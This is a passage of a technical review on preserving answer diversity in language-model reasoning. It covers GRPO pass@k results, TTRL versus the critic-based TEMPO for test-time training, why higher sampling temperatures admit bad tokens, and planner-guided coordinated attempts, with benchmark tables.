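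Ordinary GRPO can raise pass@k without a remedy for diversity loss. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's pass@32 on five benchmarks from 62.7% to 69.4%, and its pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6%. The test stopped at 32 samples, so it would hardly show losses on problems the model rarely solves.

### Training on questions without known answers

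Diversity can collapse especially fast when a model grades its own answers. In *test-time training*, a model keeps updating its weights on the questions it has to answer, without being given the correct answers. One method, TTRL, rewards attempts that agree with the majority vote, so training makes the model's most common answer even more common.

*TEMPO* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a critic, a second model that estimates whether an attempt is correct. It alternates between updating the critic on questions with known answers and using the critic's scores to train the main model on questions without known answers. The table gives accuracy / pass@8 on AIME 2024, in percent, for three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

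| Model | Before | TTRL | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B | 33.0 / 56.1 | 40.8 / 45.6 | 51.1 / 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 / 53.0 | 29.0 / 30.0 | 42.7 / 61.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.3 / 69.1 | 53.1 / 56.7 | 65.8 / 73.3 |

After TTRL, Qwen3-8B did hardly better with eight attempts than with one. Across all three models and five math benchmarks, TTRL lowered pass@8 in all 15 comparisons. TEMPO raised accuracy in all 15 and pass@8 in 12. Pass@8 fell slightly in two, both with the largest model. TEMPO's gains were smaller on the two benchmarks whose questions it had not used for training. For OLMo3-7B, accuracy rose by 3.4 and 4.6 points on those two and by 6.9 to 18.1 points on the other three.

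TTRL does not always narrow the model in this way. On GPQA Diamond, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@8 from 62.4% to 73.0%, while TEMPO reached 65.3%. TTRL was also more accurate than TEMPO.

TEMPO also improved a model that had stopped gaining from ordinary reinforcement learning. After 192 steps of ordinary training, 200 more on the same labelled problems added almost nothing to OLMo3-7B's score, while TEMPO added more than 15 points. That gain could come from retained diversity, but it could also come from a more accurate reward or from TEMPO's different training questions, which included the test questions. When the researchers stopped updating the critic, improvement levelled off after about 100 steps. TEMPO also needs a second model in memory and a supply of labelled questions, which TTRL does without.

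### Why a higher temperature lets in bad tokens

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make answers more varied, and it needs no training. But it makes unlikely tokens more probable relative to likely ones, whether they are good or bad. Suppose a model gives its usual next token a probability of 94%, ten good alternatives 0.5% each, and 10,000 useless tokens 1% between them. At a temperature of 1.5, the alternatives rise from 5% to 13% in total, and the useless tokens from 1% to 44%. At a temperature of 2, the alternatives fall back to 6%, and the useless tokens reach 86%.

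Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace the problem to two kinds of miscalibration. In *shape* miscalibration, the pattern in this example, the model puts too much probability on a few good tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail of good and bad ones. Min-p and similar rules cut off the tail, which would work if good tokens always ranked above bad ones. In *order* miscalibration, bad tokens often rank above good ones, so a strict cutoff discards good tokens and a loose one admits bad ones.

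The losses multiply across an answer's decision points. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of 20 points, only about 1% of the good answers remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that any cutoff rule that must keep nearly all answers valid faces this kind of exponential loss if good and bad tokens are mixed at enough points.

To test what better selection could recover, one experiment restricted the first two tokens of each answer to those that had led to text another model judged acceptable. Average embedding distance was 0.40, against 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff, when each ordinary method had to keep at least 80% of its outputs valid. The results varied a lot between prompts, but they suggest that the model retains good alternatives that standard sampling misses.

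This explains why a temperature of 1.5 made open-ended answers worse in Ahmed and Elafifi's test, but it is weaker evidence about pass@k. "Valid" mostly meant fluent and sensible, and the exact measurements came from tasks such as naming a random US state. The paper examines only one coding problem, where correct and incorrect programs were mixed throughout the model's ranking. Higher temperature can still raise pass@k, as it did for Codex, as long as it adds more correct answers than it ruins.

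### Giving each attempt a different approach

Independent samples repeat one another because none depends on the others. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each attempt its own plan. A *planner* model writes four short outlines in one response, each suggesting a different approach. An *executor* model then writes a full solution from each outline. For more attempts, the process repeats with new outlines.

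Coordinating attempts can help even if no single attempt gets better. If four independent attempts each succeed 20% of the time, at least one succeeds 59% of the time. If each attempt instead uses an approach that works in different cases, so that no two succeed together, at least one succeeds 80% of the time, which is the maximum for four such attempts.

The researchers used Qwen3 reasoning models as executors and the corresponding base models as planners. In a second version, they trained the planner with GRPO, rewarding it whenever at least one of the four solutions was correct, and left the executor unchanged. The table shows average results on AIME 2024 to 2026 with a planner and executor of the same size.

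| Executor | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Independent samples | 25.4% | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| | Untrained planner | 25.2% | 39.5% | 57.8% |
| | Trained planner | 27.5% | 41.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Independent samples | 37.2% | 49.4% | 65.6% |
| | Untrained planner | 31.6% | 49.8% | 66.7% |
| | Trained planner | 39.8% | 53.1% | 70.0% |

The trained planner improved every measure. Across five benchmarks, it raised pass@64 by an average of 6.4 points for the smaller executor and 3.6 for the larger one, and by up to 13.4 points on a single benchmark. On average, 32 planned attempts solved more problems than 64 independent ones. The untrained 4-billion-parameter planner also raised pass@64, but it lowered the larger executor's pass@1 by 5.6 points, so an outline can push a model away from an approach that would have worked.

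Wu, Bai and colleagues had GPT-5-mini group the smaller model's solutions by approach. The solutions were most varied overall with the untrained planner, but pass@64 was higher with the trained one. The trained planner increased variety among correct solutions. Its higher pass@1 also suggests that some outlines were better advice, so coordination may not account for all of the gain.

Planning leaves the executor's weights unchanged, so it does not undo a collapse. It draws on two sources of variety that ordinary sampling misses. One is the set of approaches the executor can carry out but rarely chooses. The other is the base model, which still has the variety the executor lost and restores some of it by writing the outlines. The researchers found that reasoning models made poor planners because they tended to settle on one strategy and start solving the problem. An outline is of little use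 if the executor can no longer carry it out, and executors followed their outlines only about 70% of the time.

Planning also helped e3-1.7B, an executor trained to explore more, whose solutions were already more varied. The untrained planner raised its pass@64 by 4.4 points and the trained one by 3.3, so planning can complement training that protects diversity. All these gains are in pass@k, and Wu, Bai and colleagues did not test whether they remain when voting or an imperfect reward model selects the answer. They also did not train an executor on the solutions it produced from plans, which would show whether coordinated attempts also give reinforcement learning more to learn from.
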